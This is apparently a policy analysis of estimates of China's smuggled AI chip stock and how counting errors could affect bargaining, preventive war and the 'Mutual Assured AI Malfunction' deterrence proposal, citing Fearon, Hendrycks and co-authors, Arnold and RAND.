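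The smuggled reserve resembles Huaweiopolis much less than China's total stock does. It consists largely of H100s, H200s and Blackwells, which are among the best training chips in the country. ChinaTalk estimates that China's training clusters total only about 128,000 H100e, so 660,000 smuggled H100e could matter far more for training than their share of the total stock suggests. An outsider judging whether China could train a leading model would learn more from the number of these chips, and how many are at one site, than from the national total.

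In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. His SCALE Act, introduced in spring 2026, would instead limit the performance of each exported chip to 110% of the best that China can make at scale. Officials could check that limit without knowing how many chips China has.

### Ten days of Nvidia's output

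Nvidia makes 23 million H100e a year, or about 63,000 a day, so the median estimate of smuggled compute equals about ten and a half days of its production. Google's chips add to the American total. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped two million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is enough to match the smuggled compute in about a month. On these numbers, even a large counting error would barely change the balance of compute between the United States and China.

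But Nvidia's output is split among hundreds of customers, so the reserve looks much bigger when compared with a single company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The smuggled reserve equals almost two-fifths of that. A year earlier, OpenAI had about 384,000 H100e and Anthropic about 209,000, so the reserve is larger than the two companies' combined compute at that time.

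This comparison would favour China only if China put the chips under one organisation. They probably belong to many buyers, including rival AI companies that compete for staff and customers. The state could order them to hand over their chips, but that would disrupt their businesses and alert many people to the project.

A reserve also gives its holder a head start in a short crisis. Installed chips can switch to another job within days, while chips that Nvidia makes this week may not start work for months. The advantage disappears in a long contest because rivals keep adding chips. A government should therefore pay more attention to the reserve if it is worried about a single secret training run than if it is worried about the next five years.

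### Why hidden strength can lead to war

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war harms both sides and they could instead agree in advance on the settlement it would probably produce. One of his answers is that each state knows more about its own strength than its rival does and has reasons to misrepresent it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each side more than 40. Suppose the second state then has hidden forces that raise its chance of winning to 75%, so it expects 65 from war. The first state still thinks the odds are even and won't give up more than 60, so the second refuses. They fight, although a 30–70 split would have been better for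 both, because the first state's true chance of winning is 25% and it can expect only 15 from war.

The stronger state could try to avoid this by revealing its forces. Merely claiming to be strong proves little, because a weak state would make the same claim to get a better deal. But real proof may show the enemy what to attack. A government with an uncounted stock of chips would face the same difficulty. Showing the chips to inspectors would support its claim to be strong, but would also expose its suppliers to sanctions and its buildings to sabotage.

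Fearon instead explains preventive war by states' inability to make binding promises. Suppose both states know that one state's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 75% next year. That state may promise not to demand more then, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. The other state expects 40 from a war now but could get only 15 to 35 from a settlement next year, so it may attack first.

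This second problem can arise even if nobody hides anything, but hidden compute can make it worse because a rival may wrongly believe that power is about to shift. Both arguments apply to AI only to the extent that more compute brings a large military or economic advantage. If extra chips mainly make chatbots cheaper, a rival has little reason to fight over them.

### What deterrence by sabotage requires

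*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies similar reasoning to AI. (Wang also made the unsupported claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s.) The paper argues that no great power would let another gain decisive control through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that tried could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference and then, if necessary, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If both sides expect sabotage, neither should start a sprint. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

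To make that threat credible, a state has to notice a rival's dangerous AI project in time, tell it apart from an ordinary commercial one and find the computers it depends on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to supply much of this information, and they also suggest that states could reassure one another through inspections. Separately, they want governments to track advanced chips roughly as they track nuclear material, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors.

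A large training run is the easiest use to detect. A cluster of 200,000 H100e would draw 165 to 420 megawatts, far above the minimum size that satellites can usually detect. But images alone wouldn't reveal whether the site was training a dangerous model or running a shopping service. Deployment is harder to track and stop because an operator can run copies of a trained model at many small sites, wherever there are enough chips.

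A hidden reserve would also make sabotage less effective. Suppose a rival disabled a Chinese cluster of 200,000 H100e. If China had another 460,000 in reserve, the cluster's owner could resume training from a saved copy of the model once it had connected replacement chips at another site. The rival would therefore need a good estimate of China's total stock as well as the cluster's location.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects to superintelligence deterrence mainly because AI progress is hard to observe. He argues that chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, and that DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people who were watching for Chinese advances. A state that relies on such signs may miss a real threat, or may attack in response to a false one.

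*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by the American policy institute RAND, also questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, each side keeps forces that can survive an attack and strike back, so neither gains by going first. MAIM depends on stopping a rival before it finishes, which rewards acting early. Hidden chips would make MAIM less stable because they are hard to destroy, even though the same quality in hidden submarines can make nuclear deterrence more stable.

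### The costs of counting wrong

If the United States thought China had 1.5 million H100e when it had 2.8 million, the missing 1.3 million would be enough for six clusters of 200,000 H100e each. American officials might conclude that export controls had left China unable to attempt a leading model, and therefore look less closely for one. They might then see no clear sign of the mistake until China had finished a model. They could also overestimate their lead and so be too relaxed about a slowdown in their own AI development.

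The opposite error, an overcount, can make officials act against a project that does not exist. In an invented example, officials put the harm from a successful secret sprint at 100 and the harm from sabotage, including retaliation, at 20, so they would act if they thought the chance of a sprint was above 20%. A stock of 1.5 million H100e might lead them to put that chance at 10%, and a stock of 2.8 million at 30%. Mistaking the smaller stock for the larger would then be enough to trigger the sabotage. When the feared loss is very large, even a small probability can seem to justify drastic action.

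Short of sabotage, officials could put more money into their own AI projects, cut back on safety testing to save time, or tighten export controls. China might respond to any of these by hiding more chips, which would make the next American estimate even less certain.

But a high count doesn't always lead to a harsher policy. Huang argued that there is little point in withholding chips from China because it already has enough compute. Someone who wants tighter enforcement can cite the same high count as proof that smuggling is out of control. Chinese developers benefit from low estimates when they want to look efficient or avoid sanctions, and from high ones when they want customers to trust that they can meet demand. Fearon's incentives to misrepresent therefore affect the public figures long before any crisis.

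A better count would reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because two governments could agree that China has 1.9 million H100e and still disagree about what it is doing with them. Before risking a war, a government would need evidence that someone was bringing the best chips together and starting a training run, and that the resulting model would be dangerous.
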